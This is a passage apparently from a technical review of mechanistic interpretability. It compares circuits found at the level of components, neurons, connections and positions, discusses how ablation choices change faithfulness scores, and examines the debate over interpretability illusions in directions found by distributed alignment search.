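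Addition is an exception at the component level. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks using only components that appeared in every example circuit, and separated the components both tasks used from those only one used. Ablating the components that only addition used removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the task that used them, or more.

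### Addition and science questions in Gemma 2 2B

Two researchers might each describe how Gemma 2 2B does addition and answers ARC Easy science questions. The model has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads.

The first researcher can access only whole components. The EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 MLP blocks and no heads, and the one for ARC Easy consists of 22 MLP blocks and one head. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so the circuits must share at least 20. Ablating either circuit damages a given task by about the same amount, so this researcher would probably conclude that the model uses the same general mechanism for both tasks.

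The second researcher can access the neurons. Of the 239,616 neurons, about 850 are in the addition circuit and about 460 are in the ARC Easy circuit. The addition circuit shares an average of only 25 neurons with another task's circuit. Ablating the addition neurons removes all accuracy on addition, and ablating the ARC Easy neurons removes more than half of the accuracy on those questions. Ablating another task's neurons removes less than a third of the accuracy on either task. This researcher would conclude that the model uses largely separate mechanisms for different tasks. But the 850 addition neurons make up only about 4% of the neuron circuit for any one sum, so they are a poor description of how the model adds two particular numbers.

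The two findings are compatible because addition and science questions can depend on the same MLP blocks but on different neurons among the 9,216 in each block. Shared blocks therefore don't imply that the tasks share an algorithm.

### How much of the model did each ablation remove?

Li and Subramani also switched off much more of the model at the component level than at the neuron level. In Llama 3.2 3B, the component circuit for addition has 57 components (29 attention heads and all 28 MLP blocks), so zeroing this circuit switches off all 229,376 MLP neurons as well as the heads. The neuron circuit for the same task contains 916 neurons.

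Removing every MLP block would probably break every task, not just the one the circuit came from. The small specificity gap for components may therefore be partly because the ablation was too destructive to distinguish between tasks. The necessity measure has a related problem in Gemma 2 2B, where the addition circuit uses 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and leaves too few for a random set of the same kind.

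Results at other circuit sizes suggest that size matters. When Li and Subramani took only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. When they took the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the EAP-IG specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. But size doesn't explain everything, because most component circuits showed no clear gap at 5% either, though many of these circuits already contained a large share of the MLP blocks. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of neurons at both levels.

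Size does not explain why the neuron circuits are specific to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for ARC Challenge has 173 neurons, while the circuits for the other five tasks average about 2,600. Yet ablating the 173 neurons reduced accuracy on ARC Challenge about twice as much as ablating another task's circuit did.

High reuse among components is also weaker evidence than it looks, because reuse has to be high if nearly every example's circuit contains nearly every MLP block. Li and Subramani also tracked a small model, OLMo-2-1B, through training and found that component reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still near chance on most of the tasks. A consistent circuit therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has learned a mechanism for the task.

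### Crowded blocks or general machinery?

Li and Subramani offer two explanations for why component circuits overlap. The first is that a block contains thousands of neurons and can represent even more features, so unrelated tasks will often need the same block for different reasons. The second is that models learn general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, and reuse them in many tasks. The overlap would then be a property of the model rather than a failure of the method.

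To look for general operations, they examined the 17 components that belong to all six EAP-IG task circuits in Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen are MLP blocks, whose roles they did not analyse. The other three are attention heads:

- Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker that begins the text. Researchers call this an attention sink, since the marker carries little information about the prompt.
- Head 15.18 attends mainly to the body of the prompt. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, and 47% on the names in indirect object sentences.
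- Head 9.21 divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

Head 15.18 seems to pick out relevant words across tasks, but the evidence comes from attention patterns on 16 prompts per task. Li and Subramani did not test what the head copies or how the model uses it in each task.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found the same overlap among MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and in four models that Li and Subramani did not study. They compared circuits for ten tasks, from subject-verb agreement to naming capital cities, and every circuit contained every MLP block. They call these blocks and their connections an "MLP backbone". Removing the backbone from the comparison at least halved the size of the circuits.

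For the MLP blocks, the small overlap between neuron circuits favours crowding, since two tasks that used the same general operation in a block would probably share neurons there. But EAP-IG tends to leave out general neurons that work the same way on the two prompts it compares. It multiplies by the difference in a neuron's activation between the prompts, so a neuron that responds equally to "47 + 63" and "25 + 31" gets a score of zero, even if the model's answer depends on it. The whole block still gets a score if any of its other neurons change.

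Tasks may also differ in how the model connects the components they share. Although every MLP block was in every circuit in the study of ten tasks, the median overlap between circuits was only 0.11 when the researchers compared connections. (An overlap of 1 means that two circuits are identical, and 0 that they share nothing.)

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit of connections for one task could perform another. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which box holds which object. The circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Circuits of whole components can therefore separate tasks if researchers also select the connections and test the circuit by keeping only it instead of removing it. These experiments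 changed both the units and the test, so they don't show which change made the difference.

### Why do so few neurons recur?

Li and Subramani's definition of the task circuit accounts for some of the low reuse. If each example's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, a given neuron would appear in about 10% of the circuits. A neuron that appears in 40% of the actual circuits is four times as common, but the task circuit still excludes it because it falls below the 50% threshold.

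Nikankin and colleagues found arithmetic neurons that respond only when the answer lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. A neuron that fires for one sum in five would rarely reach the reuse threshold, even if the model solved every example in the same way. We would therefore expect a large collection of such neurons to show low reuse on addition.

A task as people define it may also involve more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect object sentences, and found a separate circuit for each variant. Each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

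Wu and colleagues found that wording can matter as much. In GPT-2 small, the sentence patterns they used for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They suggest defining a task by the circuit it uses, instead of assuming that all prompts a person would group together share a circuit.

Learned features might be more consistent than neurons if the only problem were that neurons respond to several unrelated things. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B using published SAEs on the residual stream. The averages below are for EAP-IG, and the specificity gap is given as a share of the original accuracy.

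| Gemma 2 2B | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The features behaved much like neurons, although their circuits were about a tenth of the size. Most of the gain in reuse came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. SAEs with four times as many features gave similar results on the three tasks the researchers checked. The evidence comes from one model, and at some layers the SAEs missed up to 53% of the variation in the residual stream, which ablating features left in place.

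Averaging over examples can hide the features that solve the indirect object task. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples, the model still chose the right name every time. When they instead ablated each example's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence pattern, while the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next. A task circuit built from the shared features therefore leaves out the features that pick out the name.

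### How much depends on the attribution method?

EAP-IG and RelP often identify different units as important. Their circuits for the same task overlap by 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG component circuits for different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average, so changing the method alters a component circuit more than changing the task does.

In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up over 90% of EAP-IG's component circuits, while RelP selects many more heads. In the Llama models, the difference is smaller and usually reversed. The choice of method also affects the conclusion about specificity, since RelP component circuits in the Gemma models had specificity gaps of about 13 points, compared with about one point or less for EAP-IG. But the RelP circuits had a necessity of only about 0.1, so ablating them did little more damage than ablating random components.

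*RelP* (2025) reports that RelP estimates the effects of activation patching better than standard attribution patching does, particularly for MLP outputs. That comparison did not include EAP-IG, so it doesn't show which component circuits to trust.

The settings of a single method can matter just as much. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes an experiment with EAP-IG on the task of completing a range of years. Taking the median score over examples instead of the sum, and changing the type of patch, produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with a method that removes connections one at a time and found overlaps between 0.28 and 0.60.

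The broad contrast in Li and Subramani's study is more reliable than the individual circuits, because it appeared with both attribution methods and both kinds of ablation. A claim that a particular MLP block or neuron belongs to a task's circuit needs further evidence, such as real patching of that unit.

### Earlier claims that tasks share circuits

These results complicate earlier claims of circuit reuse. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the indirect object task and Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both (78%). Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, similarly found that GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B use a shared sub-circuit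 to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months.

Li and Subramani object that studies finding shared components don't establish whether those components implement a common algorithm or are needed for every task. Their own component circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 with no obvious common algorithm, so a high overlap is weak evidence of one unless it is compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks.

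The objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues. They patched only paths between attention heads, so MLP blocks, which account for much of the overlap in Li and Subramani's study, could not have inflated their 78%. Merullo and colleagues also point out that the circuit other researchers found in GPT-2 small for completing a range of years uses almost entirely different heads from the indirect object circuit.

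Merullo and colleagues also worked out what the shared heads do. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and later heads copy the answer. The main difference is in the heads between these two steps. In the indirect object task, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects a different set of heads directs them towards the right object.

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right, partly because its inhibition heads were active but not suppressing the wrong colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit work as it does in the indirect object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from that task's circuit. This is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap alone, although it covers one pair of tasks in one model. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects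 in Transformers* (2026) likewise concludes that reuse can occur but researchers shouldn't assume it in other settings.

Heads shared by two tasks may still receive different information in each. Franco and colleagues compared indirect object sentences in four languages and found that the models reused the same components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

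## Does a circuit's score depend on how finely it is tested?

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object task consists of 26 heads and particular connections between them. They got their faithfulness score of 87% by ablating the heads outside the circuit, which left every connection between the remaining heads intact, including some that are not in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ablated every connection outside the circuit instead. In the accompanying post, they report an average of close to 150%. The circuit's own connections favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, so the extra connections in the original test must, on balance, have lowered the logit difference.

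### Keeping a unit or keeping its connections

A graph with four units shows how the two kinds of test differ. Suppose A, B and C are heads in successive layers and D is the output. Each unit takes input from every earlier unit, so there are six connections. A search selects three of these connections for the circuit.

| Connection | In the circuit? | Source-level test | Edge-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
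| A → B | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| A → C | No | Keep | Ablate |
| A → D | No | Keep | Ablate |
| B → C | No | Keep | Ablate |
| B → D | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| C → D | Yes | Keep | Keep |

A source-level test keeps all of a unit's outgoing connections if the circuit contains at least one of them. A, B and C each have a connection in the circuit, so this test ablates nothing and the circuit scores 100%. An edge-level test keeps only the three selected connections. If the full logit difference is 4.0, and 2.0 of that travels along A → D, the circuit recovers only 2.0 and scores 50%.

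The edge-level test requires finer access to the model, because overwriting A's output changes the input to every later unit. To cut A → D but keep A → B, the researcher needs two versions of A's output, one from the original prompt and one from an altered prompt. B then receives a sum containing the original version, and D receives one containing the altered version. If the receiving unit is a head, the tool must also change that head's input without changing the input to the other heads in its block. A pre-hook on the attention block can't do this, because it changes the input of all the heads together.

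### How ACDC selects connections

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on circuits that they found with ACDC (automated circuit discovery). Conmy and colleagues introduced this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likens the model to a web of tangled cables from which ACDC removes those the task does not need. It works as follows:

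1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, and save every unit's output from both runs.
2. Start at the logits and work back towards the input, taking each unit's incoming connections one at a time.
3. Replace the value on that connection with its value from the altered prompt. Connections removed earlier also carry altered values. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the full model's.
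4. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

On the task of completing a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. These included all five component types that earlier researchers had found by hand.

The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests connections. If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, ACDC tends to remove the one it tests first and keep the other. Small differences between sets of prompts can also push a connection's measured effect above or below the threshold. ACDC may therefore return different circuits even when the model computes the answer the same way.

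### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated whether models use different circuits for rare and common words. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target word, whatever the words mean. In the altered prompt, other random words replace the repeated five, so nothing in the prompt indicates which word comes next.

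The researchers grouped words into bands by how often they occur in The Pile, the Pythia models' training text. Each band covers about a 3.5-fold range of frequencies. The main experiments used four bands of 703 lower-case words, matched for length so that rare words were not also longer. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The researchers extracted three circuits for each of the five conditions in each of five models, using a fresh set of prompts each time, for a total of 75. They chose one threshold per model using the control prompts, so differences between bands could not come from different thresholds.

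| Pythia model | Connections in the model | Share kept by ACDC | Overlap between circuits from the same band | Overlap between circuits from different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. Circuits for rare words were also larger in all but the smallest model. They also transferred better. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the more common bands had only 71.7% on the rarer ones. A researcher could reasonably conclude from these results alone that the models have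 specialized mechanisms for rare words.

### Different connections, similar behaviour

If rare words needed their own mechanism, a circuit should work much better on its own band than on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore tested every circuit on every band at edge level. They also tested the core, the set of connections found in all five conditions.

| Pythia model | Core alone | Full circuit on its own band | Full circuit on other bands |
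|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30% | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 62% | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 51% | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 42% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 12% | 88% | 86% |

The circuits did almost as well on other bands as on their own. Their average gain over the core's accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band. The low scores for Pythia-70M are partly due to the model's own accuracy, which is only 30% to 67%, depending on the band.

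Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute these gains to connections that appear in only one band's circuit. However, the gains equal the whole difference between the core and the full circuits, and they found in another analysis that connections unique to one band add almost nothing. The gains therefore probably come from all the connections outside the core, not just those unique to one band. This doesn't affect the comparison between bands.

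In the four models above 70M parameters, a looser core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits. The models seem to have several interchangeable routes, and ACDC keeps different ones on different runs. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same band. Yet circuits from one set of prompts worked almost equally well on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization", meaning that circuits differ in structure without a corresponding difference in what they compute.

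Source-level testing would have hidden much of this. In Pythia-1.4B, it raised the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points, from 12% to about 97%. The full circuits, which contain more connections, scored only 88% at edge level. A researcher who used only the source-level test would think the core was nearly complete and have little reason to look for the other connections the model needs. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 22 points. These increases are for a deliberately incomplete circuit, and a full circuit that already scores 88% could gain at most 12 points.

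### How strong is the case against specialisation?

A small advantage remained on each circuit's own band, averaging 1.6 to 2.9 points depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their use of values from altered prompts for ablation, because it disappeared when they set values to zero. But zero ablation left the circuits in the three largest models near chance, so it was very unlikely to reveal an advantage there. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but the estimate was about 7 points in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. A small amount of real specialisation therefore remains possible.

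The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models above 70M, the output followed the copied prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. This result is for the layer where copying worked best, which in two models was the last or close to it. By then the stream largely contains the answer, so the experiment is better evidence of how the model represents the answer than of how it finds it.

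The models do process rare words differently in one respect. When the researchers converted the residual stream into word predictions after each layer, the prediction settled at a later layer for rare words than for common ones in all five models. The circuits reproduced this delay, but its cause is unknown.

A finding of no difference is more convincing if the test can detect a difference when one exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the last token and copies whatever followed it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and gives an answer memorised during training.

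Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads in the last three layers disrupted copying but not memory, and ablating the MLP blocks there did the reverse. The two rules evidently used different parts of these six models. When the researchers ran the full procedure on them, the circuits differed in both structure and function:

| Average over six models | Same rule | Different rules |
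|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy on the other circuit's prompts | 99.9% | 57.7% |

Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two largely separate mechanisms, but the experiment doesn't show that it can detect two that share most of their parts. Any special treatment of rare words would probably share most of its parts with the treatment of other words.

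The results were similar on subject-verb agreement, where the model had to choose between "is" and "are" despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Across the three frequency bands that the researchers could match for word length, a circuit's average advantage on its own band was 0.2 to 1.9 points and was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task, and they no longer transferred better in four of the five models, so the earlier asymmetry in transfer probably came from circuit size. The researchers did not repeat the source-level test on this task.

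All this evidence comes from one model family and from circuits made of connections between whole heads and MLP blocks. It does not rule out specialisation at a finer level, such as in the signals that reach head 9.9.

### How the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues had already shown that a circuit's score depends on many details of the test. They list six choices:

- the size of the units
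- whether to ablate units, connections or whole paths from input to output
- what replaces the original values
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to run the original prompt and insert altered values, or the reverse
- whether to ablate the circuit itself or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same set of choices.

For the indirect object circuit, ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating heads. Replacing values with those from a single three-name sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average over many such sentences, and ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Wang and colleagues had averaged over only about seven sentences per wording, and the score rose when Miller and colleagues used more. Miller and colleagues used a larger set to get their figure of nearly 150%, so the increase from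 87% does not come only from ablating connections.

The score can also depend on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, while the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues calculated percentages first, the score was substantially higher, and a few prompts exceeded 10,000%. Such percentages can occur when the full model gives the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one, because the calculation divides by that small difference. An average near 100% can therefore hide a circuit that is far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others.

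Scores for other circuits changed as much. Heimersheim and Janiak's circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, about the same as the full model's 56%. Heimersheim and Janiak had specified the token positions at which the circuit works but had not limited their test to those positions. The score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues applied that limit, which suggests that the circuit's heads also matter at other positions.

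Nanda and colleagues found a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the replacement values came from another athlete's prompt, whereas random guessing would give 33%. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement values pushed the model towards a wrong answer. This result does not contradict the conclusion Nanda and colleagues drew, as they wanted only to find where the model recalls the sport.

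Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines what the circuit has to do, so there may be no single right test. Their clearest example is a small transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary if the researcher replaces its value with one from another input, because nothing changes, but the program fails if the researcher sets the value to zero.

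Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, but their search methods ablated with values from other inputs, which gave no reason to keep it. ACDC and two other methods therefore seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted all three methods to work on connections and used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

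The same question arises for the sentence about Mary and John. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves in place the step that determines that a name should come next. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to perform that step, so a lower score may only mean that its task was harder.

### Treating each position separately

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to keep or remove each connection at all token positions together. Haklay and colleagues developed a method that decides separately for each position. In GPT-2 small, they found that merging positions exaggerates small effects that occur at many positions about as much as it hides effects that cancel. On the indirect object task, they ranked connections by total effect over all positions and by largest effect at any position. The two rankings differed in 17.5% of their top 1% of connections, compared with 3.6% between different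 subsets of the data.

Separating positions increases the number of connections in the graph from 32,491 to about 590,000 for a typical sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 small. In Llama 3 8B, the separated graph has about 25.7 million. Some of these connections run between positions within a single head, such as the one from the key at "Mary" to the head's output at the final "to". To score such a connection, Haklay and colleagues replace one query, key or value with its altered version, recompute the head's output exactly, and use attribution patching from there onwards. They then build the circuit backwards from the logits, always adding the highest-scoring connection that leads into a unit already in the circuit.

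The resulting circuits matched the model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits with merged positions. On the task of completing a range of years, they reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer. When positions are merged, a connection that matters only at the final word must stay in the circuit at every other word too.

Position-level circuits are harder to find when sentences differ in length, because the seventh token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each sentence into spans with fixed roles. In sentences about when an event happened, for example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both fill the event span. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose the spans and apply them to each sentence.

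The size of the spans also affected the score. For the range of years, Claude at first put all four digits of the starting year in one span. Small circuits built this way were less faithful than those built with human-designed spans, which separated the first two digits from the last two. When the researchers told Claude which tokens most affected the model's output, it made the same separation, and the difference in faithfulness largely disappeared. Spans must also come in the same order in every sentence, so the researchers had to analyse "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John" separately.

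A small circuit might make a model seem less biased than it is. Haklay and colleagues studied a set of sentences in which Llama 3 8B always matches a pronoun to the wrong profession because of a gender stereotype. Some small circuits often chose the right profession, but the biased answers returned as the researchers added connections. The effect was stronger when the circuits distinguished positions.

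Merging positions could also hide a difference between circuits for rare and common words. If two bands used the same connection at different positions, a circuit with merged positions would still transfer between them. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked how the estimated importance of shared connections was spread over the five repeated words. The spread differed more between bands than between repeated runs on the same band, by a tiny but statistically reliable amount. They did not extract position-level circuits to find out whether this difference matters.

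### What a comparable score needs

For two scores to be comparable, both papers need to report Miller and colleagues' six choices, the output measure, and the order of averaging. They should also say which prompts supplied the replacement values and how many there were. The score of a fully ablated model gives a baseline, and the spread across individual prompts shows whether large errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

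Miller and colleagues recommend that the test match the claim. If a paper specifies a circuit by its connections and positions, the test should keep only those connections at those positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend reporting an edge-level score as the main result, with the source-level score as an upper bound. However, the bound does not always hold for logit differences, because extra connections can oppose the answer, as they seem to do in the indirect object circuit.

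Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Researchers should test two circuits on each other's prompts before claiming that they are different mechanisms.

A full description of a score can be short. For Wang and colleagues' circuit, it could read: "The circuit's average logit difference was 87% of the full model's average. At every position where the circuit does not use a head, we replaced that head's output with its average over about seven three-name sentences per wording. We left the MLP blocks and all connections between the remaining heads intact."

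## Can finer access mislead?

Finer access has mostly helped so far, but it also gives researchers more candidates to test, and some may pass for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. The risk is greatest with directions in activation space, because researchers often find a direction by training it to pass the test.

### A direction that works when the whole plane does not

A common way to find such a direction is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher states a hypothesis about what the model represents. Gradient descent then looks for a direction along which patching changes the model's answers as the hypothesis predicts. If $h$ is the activation on the current prompt and $h'$ the activation on another, patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

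$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. Their example is a tiny network that returns its input unchanged. On input $x$, its three hidden values are $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. They call $h_1$ disconnected because the output does not depend on it, and $h_2$ dormant because it could change the output but is zero on every input.

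The illusion arises in the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The table shows the effect of patching values from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1.

| Patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

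Along the halfway direction, the two runs differ only because $h_1$ differs. The patch spreads that difference equally over both coordinates, so $h_2$ becomes 2 and the output rises by 4. The direction therefore seems to store the input. But patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has no effect on the output, so a researcher who could patch them only as a pair would have reached the right conclusion.

This can happen in MLP blocks because many dimensions of their activations are disconnected. In GPT-2 small, the final projection of a block maps 3,072 activations to 768 output coordinates, which leaves at least 2,304 disconnected dimensions. A trained direction can freely combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one, while patching a single neuron combines them only if the neuron's axis happens to have components along both.

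Makelov and colleagues tested for the effect on the Mary and John task. They trained two directions to encode whether the right name comes first or second in the opening pair. One direction was in the MLP activations of layer 8 and the other in the residual stream after that layer, both at the final word. They then removed the part of each direction that should not affect later computation. For the MLP, this was the part that the final projection discards, and for the residual stream, it was the part that does not affect the name movers' queries.

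| Patched at the final word | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in those activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
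| The same direction without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would mean that the model favors neither name on average. Patching the MLP direction produces almost half that fall, although patching all the MLP activations slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the MLP direction's effect also disappears when its disconnected part is removed. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect under the same test, and it closely matches the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept the residual stream direction as part of the mechanism and reject the MLP direction.

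The MLP result could also mean that the layer 8 MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, as opposing attention heads do. Effects cancel this way in the small network, where patching along the halfway direction raises the output by 4 and patching along the perpendicular direction in the same plane lowers it by 4. Makelov and colleagues consider this explanation possible but unlikely for the MLP. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence about what the block learned. They expect to find one in any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

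### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that activations vary in some directions that don't affect the next step, and a genuine representation need not avoid them. A test that penalises any reliance on these directions can therefore reject a genuine representation.

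Wu and colleagues show this with $h_3$, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine direction in the small network. The output weights the hidden values in the proportions (0, 2, 1), so most of the $h_3$ direction is orthogonal to the output weights. When Wu and colleagues removed the orthogonal part and patched from 5 into 1, the output reached only 1.8.

They got this number by leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length, whereas the formula above requires length 1. With the correct length, the patch gives the full 5, but so does the halfway direction, because its remaining part points the same way. Without the correction, the halfway direction reaches 2.6 and looks better than $h_3$. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in this network at either length.

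The reply also disputes the experiments. GPT-2 small gets more than 90% of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues treat a direction that switches only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component seldom decides the answer alone, and that three components with effects of this size would be enough to switch it. The choice of measure matters more as units get smaller, because counting only switched answers misses heads that each supply only part of the signal. Wu and colleagues found that a trained direction within any single attention head of layer 8 switched no answers, while one in the combined attention output switched about 48%.

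Their objection is stronger for another experiment, which used facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower is. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass this test just by making the model give the other prompt's answer, so its success is little evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

### Where the dispute stands

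In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) generalize the problem, pointing out that many interventions create activations that no ordinary prompt would produce. Suppose a model's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, and two prompts give (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Patching a single neuron can therefore produce such an activation, even without a trained direction. Grant and colleagues also measured these shifts for DAS, SAEs and patches based on average differences. They consider a shift harmless if later computation ignores it, and harmful if it opens a pathway the model would not otherwise use. Whether a shift matters also depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

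*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proposes comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation has an opposing effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score was two to three times the score from patching the whole activation. Much of the excess comes from the training objective, which rewards larger effects without limit. When they trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared.

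They also mapped six small models position by position and layer by layer. At 4,630 places, patching the whole activation had no clear effect, even in combination with another part of the same layer, but DAS found a direction with a clear effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, and about three quarters of the total effect came from changes in where later heads attended.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of patching the whole activation can detect inflated effects, but an inflated effect does not always mean the explanation is wrong. This check would have exposed the MLP direction in the Mary and John task. It would also have flagged the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept, because that direction's effect is 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. It would have missed the halfway direction in the small network, whose effect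 equals that of patching all three hidden values.

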